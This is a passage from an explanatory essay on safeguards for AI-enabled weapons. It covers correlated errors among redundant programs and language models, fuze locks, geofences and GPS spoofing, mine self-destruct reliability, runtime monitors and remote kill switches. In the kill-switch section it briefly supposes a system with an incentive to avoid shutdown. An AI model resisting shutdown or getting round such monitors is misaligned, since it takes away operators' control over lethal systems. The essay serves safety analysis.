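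The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, although heat or vibration might disable only two out of three. It is even harder to apply to software. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) point to a lack of operating data for estimating shared software failures. But when both channels run the same program on the same inputs, *β* is close to 100% for programming errors.

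### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

One possible remedy is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system chooses an output by vote. Its value depends on whether the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs by students at two American universities. All the students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

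The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was correct in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees. Shared teaching cannot fully explain the overlap, because the common faults involved students from both universities. Some parts of the problem may have been harder than others.

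The experiment had limits. The programmers were students, the longest program had only about 1,000 lines, and every programmer solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

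Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in the most critical systems. Airliner designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and a single test rig would need more than 100,000 years to run for that long.

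AI tools have made additional versions of a program much cheaper to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI coding tools, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical error. They calculated the circle through three points, but the task required the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller.

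Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting a few poor programs, one of which had failed 10,469 times. Groups whose members shared an error gained very little. At the 95th percentile, a group of three failed 419 times, compared with 429 for a single program.

A summary score can hide the effect of shared failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the improvement from voting as a fraction of the improvement expected if failures were independent. If three channels each fail once in 1,000 times and 10% of failures share a cause, voting delivers about 90% of the expected improvement, but the system still fails 34 times as often as it would with independent channels.

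### Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. It carried two inertial units to measure its orientation and movement, one active and one ready to take over. They had identical hardware and software.

Much of that software came from the earlier Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and a number related to that speed became too large for the memory the program allowed for it. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. The main computer then treated an error message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that an inquiry board blamed errors in the specification and design of the inertial units' software.

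Shutting down a faulty unit would have made sense if a component had broken, because the spare would have taken over. With a software error, the same rule shut down both units. The calculation that failed was part of a routine for aligning the units on the ground and had no use after lift-off. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board called for switching that routine off after lift-off and making sure every sensor keeps sending its best available data.

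The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wings met the air, but a program called MCAS relied on only one of them during any flight. When that sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down. False readings led it to do this repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

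Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and keeps MCAS inactive if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Two sensors are enough because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so turning it off is safe. The comparison would not detect two sensors that had frozen at the same angle, as happened on the Lufthansa flight.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Developers can apply the same idea to machine learning by training several models and taking a vote. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends models with different designs or training data, because identical copies could all fail in the same way. Most evidence on how well this works comes from language models, hundreds of which have answered the same test questions.

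Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Good models all get many questions right, so they compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong. In a collection covering 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so a developer who picks the two best models may gain less from the second than expected.

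When models share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models with their majority vote. The vote was correct on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

Adding more models soon stops helping. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Averaging *N* estimates whose errors have a correlation of *r* is worth as much as averaging *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] independent ones. Thirty estimates were therefore worth only about 1.65 independent ones, and even an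 unlimited number would be worth about 1.7.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, who appear to differ from one another more than the models do.

None of these figures can serve as *β* for a weapon, because answering legal questions is very different from detecting a vehicle through an infrared camera, and the studies measure overlap in different ways. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) studies a closer case, combining several object detectors on a car in a driving simulator. It calculates upper and lower limits on what any voting rule could achieve. Suppose that a street contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and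 neither finds the dog. No voting rule could find the dog, so the best possible rule would find the person and the bicycle, and the worst would find only the person.

The choice of rule matters for weapons too. To protect non-combatants, a designer could require every detector to identify an object as a target before an attack, but let any one detector stop the attack if it detects a civilian. This would cause more false stops, and it would still fail if all the detectors made the same mistake.

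### What makes channels truly different

A second neural network trained on the same data adds little diversity. If none of the training images shows a tractor with its front loader raised, both networks may mistake the loader for a gun. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several kinds of model on the same housing data and found that the errors of its two neural networks were strongly correlated. Changing a network's layout or its random starting values may remove some shared errors, but it doesn't fill gaps in the data.

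Using different types of sensors gives more protection than duplicating one type, because they depend on different physical effects. Radar can detect a vehicle through smoke that blocks an ordinary camera, and a camera image may show that a strong radar echo comes from a metal sheet rather than a tank. The benefit shrinks if a single neural network combines the signals, since an error in that network affects all of them. To keep the channels separate, developers need at least one sensor with its own processing and its own connection to the weapon lock.

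Physics-based checks can also catch errors that a second network would repeat. If satellite navigation indicates that a munition jumped two kilometres in one second, but its accelerometers measured no such movement, the satellite position is wrong. By measuring the distance to an object that looks like a tank, radar can show that the object is only a metre long. Simple monitors outside the AI are another form of dissimilar redundancy.

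Even very different channels can share a source of information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different AI models still fail together if they all rely on the same faulty evidence. In the case of the Iranian girls' school, two unrelated models checking the building against the same outdated list could both have confirmed it as a target.

Extra sensors also do not establish a person's legal status. Radar, infrared and an ordinary camera might all correctly detect a man with a rifle without showing whether he is a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock.

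### One error in every vehicle

Vehicles in a fleet usually run the same software, so they all share its design errors. Cruise's recall covered hundreds of robotaxis, although only one had dragged a pedestrian. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, and it stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. An airline can hire other aircraft during a grounding, but an army that withdraws its only air-defence system may leave its troops unprotected. However, shared software also means that one correction can repair the whole fleet.

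Shared errors also change how harm is distributed. Suppose that a munition mistakes a tractor for a tank once in 2,000 flights, and an army launches 200 of them in one operation. If the errors are independent, there is about a 10% chance of at least one wrong attack, and several are very unlikely. If the errors all depend on one condition, such as an unfamiliar model of tractor that local farmers use, most operations will have no wrong attacks, but in one operation in 2,000, all 200 munitions could attack tractors. The average number of wrong attacks is the same in both cases, so both could receive the same rating under MIL-STD-882E.

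An enemy can exploit this uniformity, because a decoy that fools one munition will probably fool others with the same model. An army could reduce the danger by running different software on different parts of its fleet. Developers would then have to test, protect and repair each version, and would learn more slowly how each performs in operation.

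## Limits enforced outside the AI: locks, boundaries and monitors

A second AI adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Developers therefore also set limits that hold even when the AI's decision is wrong. A lock can keep a warhead from exploding until the munition has flown, a boundary can confine the munition to one valley, and a small separate program can take over to keep the munition from flying into a hillside. These limits work best when the danger depends on something a simple sensor can measure, such as position, speed or elapsed time.

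### Locks inside the warhead

A warhead's *fuze* sets off its main explosive. *Arming* the fuze removes the last of its locks, after which a firing signal will explode the warhead. Until the fuze is armed, a *safe-and-arm device*, a kind of interlock, usually keeps the small explosive that starts the detonation physically apart from the main one.

Engineers worked out the rules for these locks long before weapons contained AI. Most First World War fuzes relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing by the U.S. Army fuze engineer Redington, the rule that two independent physical events must occur before a fuze arms dates from the Second World War. The current U.S. military standard for fuzes and their safe-and-arm devices, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), belongs to a series that goes back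 to the 1960s. It requires a fuze to have at least two safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself and each released by a different physical event. Acceleration and speed do not count as different events, because one produces the other.

An artillery shell shows how this works:

1. **Storage.** The detonator sits in a small rotor, turned out of line with the main explosive. Two locks hold the rotor in place.
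2. **Firing.** The shell accelerates at thousands of times the force of gravity, which pushes a spring-loaded pin backwards and opens the first lock. If a soldier drops the shell, the jolt is too brief to do this.
3. **Spin.** Grooves in the gun barrel make the shell spin, and the spin throws the second lock outwards. A shell that falls off a lorry doesn't spin fast enough.
4. **Delay.** The rotor starts to turn, but gears slow it down, so that the detonator comes into line only when the shell is a safe distance from the gun crew.
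5. **Impact.** The fuze is now armed, and hitting the target fires the detonator.

*MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous edition, sets limits on how often the safety features may fail, and Redington's briefing gives the same figures for munitions launched from a tube:

| Phase | Accidental arming | Accidental explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
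| Before the munition leaves its tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before it reaches a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Two locks that each fail once in 1,000 times can meet the strictest limit only if they fail independently, so the standard requires a different physical event for each.

When fuze engineers can't estimate how often software will fail, they can assume that it fails every time. In the fault tree, they set the probability that the software sends a firing signal at the wrong moment to 100%, and the design passes only if the other locks keep the overall risk within the limit. Redington calls software-controlled triggers a perfect case for this method. It also suits neural networks, since engineers don't need to know how often the network is wrong.

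The assumption is safe only if the software that sends the firing signal cannot also open the locks. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) described a draft of what is now the current edition. The draft required designers to isolate the control of safety features from everything else the munition does. Any component they could not isolate, including software, would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the same standard. A developer who let a target-recognition network help arm the warhead would then need evidence that the network met that standard, which is very hard to produce. Isolation is harder in small drones, because a drone that takes off gently from a soldier's hand does not accelerate violently or spin, and designers have to find other signs that it has launched.

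These locks serve an excellent but narrow purpose. They protect the crew, the ammunition depot and anyone on the route between them. The failure limits apply until the munition reaches a safe distance, or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". If a loitering munition's software mistakes a tractor for a tank ten kilometres away, the fuze will already have armed or will arm on schedule, as designed.

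### Boundaries, clocks and target limits

Limits must still apply after launch to protect people near the target. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires limits on time and area, among others, and developers can enforce some of these outside the AI. To set a geographic boundary, the commander draws a shape on a map. A separate computer checks the munition's position against it several times a second and cuts the firing circuit whenever the munition is outside the shape.

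A boundary lock can fail if the position it receives is false. In June 2017, about 20 ships in the Black Sea reported satellite positions at an airport on land, apparently because someone was transmitting counterfeit signals. Similar signals could give a munition's lock coordinates inside the permitted area while the munition was over a town. More thorough testing of the lock would not help, because it would be working as designed. It needs a second source of position, such as an inertial unit, and a rule that the weapon locks when the two disagree.

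The map can also be wrong. On 7 May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The U.S. government said it had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency and its maps and databases still placed the embassy at an old address. The Chinese government rejected this explanation. The bombs hit the coordinates planners had chosen, and a protected zone drawn from the same records would have covered the embassy's old address instead of its actual location.

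A *mission clock* ends the attack after a set time. It is harder to spoof because it needs no satellite signal. The clock and the munition's speed together limit how far the munition can stray after a navigation fault. At 100 kilometres per hour, it cannot be more than about 17 kilometres from its launch point after ten minutes, even if its satellite receiver gives the wrong position. The clock can also fail, for example if a crew enters the wrong time or a computer restarts in flight and begins the countdown again.

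Time limits also reduce how much the situation can change during a mission. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an empty valley at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 5% during a 30-minute mission and about 45% during a six-hour mission. But loitering munitions are useful partly because they can wait, so a short time limit makes them less useful. It also doesn't protect civilians who enter the valley before it expires.

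*Target-type limits* restrict what a weapon may attack. Britain's Brimstone missile, for instance, compares radar echoes with stored patterns for armoured vehicles, which rules out most cars and buses. Its crew can also program it to search only inside a set area and to destroy itself if it finds no match there. However, the stored patterns may also match an armoured ambulance, which is unlawful to attack while it is doing its medical work. Armies build these ambulances on the same chassis as troop carriers, and the red cross on the side does not show up in a radar echo.

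A limit on target types is only as independent of the AI as the sensor it relies on. If the AI both classifies an object and checks that its class is on the permitted list, a tractor that it misidentifies as a tank will pass the check.

### How reliable is a mine that destroys itself?

Landmines fit a broad definition of autonomous weapons because a mine attacks whatever sets off its sensor. Diplomats usually discuss them separately, but the rules on landmines are the best example of a treaty setting a numerical limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

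*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), sets two requirements for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it by using up an essential component, such as the battery, and no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days.

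These figures determine how good the backup has to be:

**P(mine still works) = P(self-destruction fails) × P(backup fails, given that self-destruction has failed)**

If 10% of mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup can fail in at most 1% of those, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Of 1,000 mines, 100 would remain, and the backup would have to disable at least 99 of them. If only 1% failed to destroy themselves, the backup could fail in one in ten of those and the mines would still comply.

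Because of the words "given that self-destruction has failed", the treaty's limit depends on how well the backup works in faulty mines. A developer might test 10,000 healthy mines and find that the backup nearly always works, but this wouldn't show that it meets the limit. Battery exhaustion is a good backup because no part has to do anything. Even so, a single fault might defeat both mechanisms. If a broken circuit stopped the self-destruct timer and also reduced the current that the mine drew, the battery would last longer in a mine that had failed to self-destruct.

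American scatterable mines begin arming as they are launched. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit agency, quotes the Army manual on the sequence. Each mine must receive two arming signals, one physical and one electronic. In the air-dropped Gator anti-tank mine, the physical signal involves a pin that the dispenser holds in place until the mine leaves, according to OSMP, an online catalogue of munitions. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock, so a mine that never receives it should never arm. After a delay that lets it come to rest, the mine tests its circuits. About 0.5% fail this test and destroy themselves immediately. The others stay active for four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and start to self-destruct when 80% of that time has passed.

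The Pentagon told GAO that the mines' self-destruct mechanism was 99.99% reliable and the backup more than 99.999% reliable. In tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, no live mine had remained. American forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the claimed failure rate, about 12 should have been left over, but Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), a company Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977.

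Pentagon officials disputed the company's data. CMS had listed 746 mines of one artillery-delivered type, although American forces said they had fired only 432. But excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231, about a hundred times the expected number. GAO noted that the Pentagon offered no figures of its own, and that its programme manager for mines had visited the site and judged the company's records thorough and accurate. Some officials suggested that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported.

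The mines that CMS found amount to 1.7% of the reported total. If each of the other six sectors had held as many, the share would have been about 12%. The Kuwaiti data therefore do not show whether the mines would have met the 10% limit that states agreed on five years later, and they do not include a count of mines that still worked after 120 days. A mine with a dead battery still contains its explosive, and CMS staff treated all the mines as dangerous. Some staff reported what they took to be Gator mines exploding more than a year after the war with nothing to set them off, possibly because of the desert heat.

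Other military sources that GAO collected gave higher failure rates than the Pentagon's headline figure. According to the Army manual, 2% to 5% of mines fail to self-destruct as intended. An Army study from 2000 found failure rates of over 7% and over 10% for two versions of the artillery-delivered anti-tank mine. Mines are less reliable on sand, snow and slopes, and 5% to 15% of scatterable mines land on their edges. A proving ground may have few of these conditions. Even under ideal conditions, 67,000 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 22,000.

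In *Landmine Policy*, a January 2020 statement, the senior Pentagon official Mercado later made a stronger claim, putting the chance that an American mine is still active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 500,000 tests without a failure. Engineers can derive such a low rate from fewer tests by multiplying the failure rates of the two mechanisms, but this again assumes that the mechanisms fail independently.

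Self-destruction can kill someone, because the mine makes itself safe by exploding. In March 2026, images from a village near Shiraz in Iran appeared to show Gator anti-tank mines. Iranian state television said that several people had been killed. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reported that the network could not verify the images and that the American military command declined to comment. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that the mines react to a large vehicle's magnetic field, that other kinds of vehicle might also set them off, and that they could explode hours or days after landing, beside someone who did not know they were there. For anti-vehicle mines like these, Protocol II sets no maximum failure rate and requires self-destruction or neutralisation, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible".

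American policy goes further than the treaty in this respect. Interim rules from the Department of War (2025), the Pentagon's new name, require every activated mine to be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a backup that deactivates it. The rules set no geographic limits on commanders' use of mines.

### Runtime monitors

A boundary lock can cut a firing circuit, but it cannot stop a drone from flying over the line or into the ground. For that, a runtime monitor has to act early enough for the vehicle to stop or turn. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design, called *Simplex*, in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. During each cycle:

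1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the vehicle by the next check.
3. It then works out whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the monitor discards it and gives control to the backup.
5. Once the vehicle is well inside its limits again, the monitor may return control to the complex controller.

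The switch has to come before the vehicle reaches the limit. Take a drone with several rotors that is flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area at its top speed. The monitor should switch to the backup, which brakes, when

**d ≤ vT + v² / (2a)**

- *d* is the distance to the boundary.
- *v* is the drone's speed.
- *T* is the time between checks, during which the drone keeps going.
- *a* is the deceleration the backup controller can rely on.

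A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between checks if its monitor checks ten times a second, and it needs 28 metres to stop if it decelerates at 4 metres per second squared. The monitor therefore takes control about 30 metres before the boundary.

The backup has to be trustworthy, and long service is one kind of evidence that it is. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight-control program uses methods from the 747. Airlines had already flown the 747 for about 25 years. A newly designed drone has no such predecessor, so its developers must rely on mathematical proof and testing.

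Simplex replaces the complex controller completely. A *control barrier function*, a method that Aaron Ames and colleagues developed in the 2010s, instead changes its commands as little as possible. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

**dh/dt ≥ −αh**

Here *dh/dt* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* (alpha) is a positive number the engineers choose. Far from the limit, *h* is large and can fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, it can fall only slowly, and at zero it cannot fall at all.

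For the drone, let *h* be its distance from the boundary and *u* the speed towards the boundary that the AI commands. The distance shrinks at the rate *u*, so the rule becomes *u* ≤ *αh*. With *α* at 0.25 per second, the drone may approach at up to 25 metres per second when it is 100 metres away, 15 at 60 metres and 5 at 20 metres. If the AI commands 15 metres per second, the filter changes nothing until the drone is 60 metres from the boundary, then slows it steadily so that it never crosses.

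This intervention begins twice as far out as the Simplex one, but it is gentler. *α* has to match how hard the drone can brake. In this example the drone must brake at up to 3.75 metres per second squared, just within its ability. With an *α* of 1, the filter would have allowed full speed until 15 metres from the line, and the drone, which needs 28 metres to stop, would have overshot by 13. More complete versions build the stopping distance into *h* to prevent this.

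The mathematical guarantee holds only if the vehicle behaves as the engineers modelled it. If a tailwind or a heavier warhead halves the drone's braking, it needs 56 metres to stop. The Simplex monitor, which takes over about 30 metres from the line, would let it overshoot by about 26 metres. The filter with *α* at 0.25 starts to slow the drone at 60 metres, so the drone would still stay inside, but by a very small margin. Neither design helps if the satellite position is wrong by two kilometres.

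### Monitors in fighter aircraft and a robotaxi

The U.S. Air Force has used a runtime monitor called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014. It prevents crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

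In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the desert until its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid collisions. Pilots annoyed by pull-ups during legitimate low flying would switch the system off, so it acts only at almost the last moment. This leaves little room for error if its map is wrong. The system also does not detect other aircraft.

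The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that its computer can imitate other aircraft or let experimental software fly it. The computer can disengage the experimental software when it exceeds preset limits. AI programs began flying the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 one of them flew practice dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that they never had to during the dogfights.

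The trials showed that learned software could manoeuvre aggressively near another aircraft while following flight-safety rules. Most of those rules concern measurable quantities, such as minimum altitude and the distance between aircraft. No one fired a weapon, and the AI did not have to identify its opponent. The flights were therefore a good test of how to contain an AI pilot, but they did not test whether it could distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

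A monitor also has to be switched on. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to reduce false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking down at a phone.

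Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour) in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the result is plausible because emergency braking only needs to detect an obstacle ahead. It does not have to predict the intentions of someone it keeps reclassifying. If Uber had left Volvo's simpler system on, it might have compensated for the failure of Uber's. It would also have braked for some false alarms, which developers of a test car have reason to avoid.

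### No simple test for "civilian"

Emergency braking works because a car should avoid hitting anything solid, so the monitor can treat a pedestrian, a cow and a fallen tree alike. A weapon is supposed to hit some things and spare others. To protect non-combatants directly, its monitor would have to distinguish them from legitimate targets, and no sensor measures whether someone is a civilian.

Engineers have no suitable *h* for a control barrier function based on a person's legal status, which, unlike distance from a boundary, can change abruptly and can't be measured with an instrument. A soldier gains protection from attack the moment he surrenders, and a civilian loses it for as long as he takes a direct part in the fighting. A program that could judge legal status would have to interpret behaviour and context, so it would be about as complex as the AI it was checking and just as hard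 to verify.

Developers can use rules based on things that are easier to measure than a person's legal status. A monitor might block any attack within 200 metres of a listed hospital, or any attack where an infrared sensor detects a warm object roughly the size of a person near the target. Such rules can save lives, but they also block many lawful attacks, since the sensor detects soldiers as well as civilians, and they miss a child hidden from the sensor by a vehicle's metal roof. The infrared rule would be almost unusable for an army that fights mainly against infantry, but it might rarely affect one that hunts radar stations at sea.

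Sometimes a cruder limit is enough. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung out of its intended line of fire while shooting, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. The gun could operate under computer control, and early press reports suggested a software fault. A military inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure in which a small pin sheared off. If the inquiry was right, software did not select the soldiers as targets, though people still cite the accident as a case of a robot weapon attacking its own side.

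An interlock that stops the gun from firing outside a permitted arc would address either cause. It would not need to identify anyone, because on a firing range the safe directions are known in advance. But it would have to measure where the barrels actually point, because a broken part could let the gun swing away from the angle the computer requested. In battle the same interlock could protect a neighbouring gun crew, but not a civilian aircraft that crossed the permitted arc.

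### Limits under discussion at the United Nations

In 2023 the CCW expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage, as well as the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The agreed wording includes no figures comparable to the 10% and 1 in 1,000 limits for mines, so a six-hour mission over a town and a ten-minute mission over open sea could both count as limited in duration and area.

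Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, and they are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing the CCW's existing protocols, including the one on mines, Anews reported.

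Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations. Landmine campaigners who were dissatisfied with Protocol II took a similar route in the 1990s, helping bring about a separate treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined it, and Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left it over the past year.

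## Remote kill switches and the loss of contact

A boundary lock or a runtime monitor enforces only the limits that engineers set in advance. A kill switch lets a person stop a system for any reason, including one that nobody foresaw, such as a wedding party walking into the target area. But the stop command has to pass through several devices, usually including a radio link, and the system may keep running if any of them fails.

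### From the switch to the crash

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory built a kill switch for test flights with several drones at once. Its safety rules assigned an operator and an observer to each drone, which becomes impractical as the groups grow. Marshall and Everson (2019), in *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System for Multi-Agent Unmanned Aerial*, describe how one person can use it to disable any of eight drones, or all of them. The main danger is a "fly away", in which a faulty drone leaves the test area, and the laboratory would rather crash the drone than let that happen. A stop command goes through six steps:

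1. **Switch.** The operator flips a numbered switch for one drone, or a kill-all switch. This step fails if the operator doesn't notice the problem or picks the wrong drone. The kill-all switch is for cases where nobody can tell which drone is misbehaving, or where several fail together.
2. **Encoding.** A small computer in the ground station reads the switches and turns their positions into a message one byte long. A power cut or a programming error here could disable the switches for every drone.
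3. **Radio.** The ground station broadcasts the message between six and seven times a second for as long as the switch is on. Distance, a badly placed antenna or jamming can keep it from arriving.
4. **Receiver.** A separate unit on the drone, with its own radio, computer and battery, checks whether the message applies to that drone. A flat battery or a wrong identity number would make it miss the command.
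5. **Power cut-off.** The unit opens a relay, an electrically controlled switch, and the flight controller loses power. If the relay sticks, the drone keeps flying.
6. **Safe state.** The drone falls, and the unit sends back a confirmation that turns on a light at the ground station. The crash is safe only if nobody is underneath.

The kill switch unit on the drone shares no power or software with the flight controller, so it still works if the flight controller has frozen. The flight software also has no direct way to block the shutdown command, which would matter more with a system that had an incentive to avoid shutdown. This resembles a category 0 stop on a factory machine, which cuts the power immediately.

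In bench tests, all eight units responded within a fraction of a second. However, more than twenty standard messages arriving together could crash a radio until someone restarted it, so the designers cut each message to a single byte. Even then, the ground station missed some replies when all eight units confirmed a command at once. Its lights therefore updated late, and an operator might not know for a moment whether the drones had carried out the command.

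Outdoors, Marshall and Everson tried the switch on a drone standing on the ground with its rotors spinning. The flight controller lost power almost immediately, but the rotors turned for another 2.5 seconds because the motor controllers had a separate power supply. The bench test could not have revealed this, since it used a light in place of each relay. They also drove one unit 664 metres away by truck. The signal dropped out several times, for up to a few seconds, until they adjusted the antenna. The radio's specified range is 28 kilometres with a clear line of sight. They had not yet tested the switch on a flying drone and recommended checking its range in the air before anyone relied on it.

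They also suggested developing a "soft kill" that would bring the drone down in a controlled landing. That would save the drone and its payload, but it requires working onboard steering, which may be what has failed.

### How far a drone travels before it stops

Even when every step works, the system keeps moving while the operator reacts and the command takes effect:

**d = v × (r + s)**

- *d* is the distance the system travels before the stop takes effect.
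- *v* is its speed.
- *r* is the operator's reaction time.
- *s* is the delay between the switch and the power cut-off.

A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 75 metres before a kill command takes effect if the operator takes 2 seconds to react and the equipment adds 0.5 seconds. The operator's reaction accounts for 60 of those metres, so a faster radio could shorten that distance by at most 15 metres.

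A drone also keeps moving after its power is cut. If its rotors kept turning for 2.5 seconds, as they did in the Army's ground test, it could cover another 75 metres. From a height of 100 metres it would then fall for about 4.5 seconds and could travel up to 135 metres further, though air resistance would reduce that distance. The test area therefore has to extend nearly 300 metres beyond the point where the operator notices a problem.

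The same calculation gives the distance from the target within which a kill switch can no longer stop a loitering munition in its final dive. If a child runs up to the target when the munition is 60 metres away, no kill switch with these delays can prevent the strike.

### Flight termination on test ranges

Missile and rocket ranges have used kill switches for decades. A *flight termination system* shuts off a vehicle's engines or breaks the vehicle up with explosives, so that the debris falls on an empty area. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets the common American requirements. Engineers must be 95% confident that the system would fail no more than once in 1,000 uses (a reliability of at least 0.999).

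Proving this directly would take about 3,000 consecutive successful tests. No programme could afford that, so the standard instead counts the requirement as met if developers follow its design rules, test each component thoroughly and check the whole system before flight. The figure is therefore a design target based on engineering practice, not a measured failure rate.

The design rules address the same weak points as in the Army's kill switch, but much more strictly:

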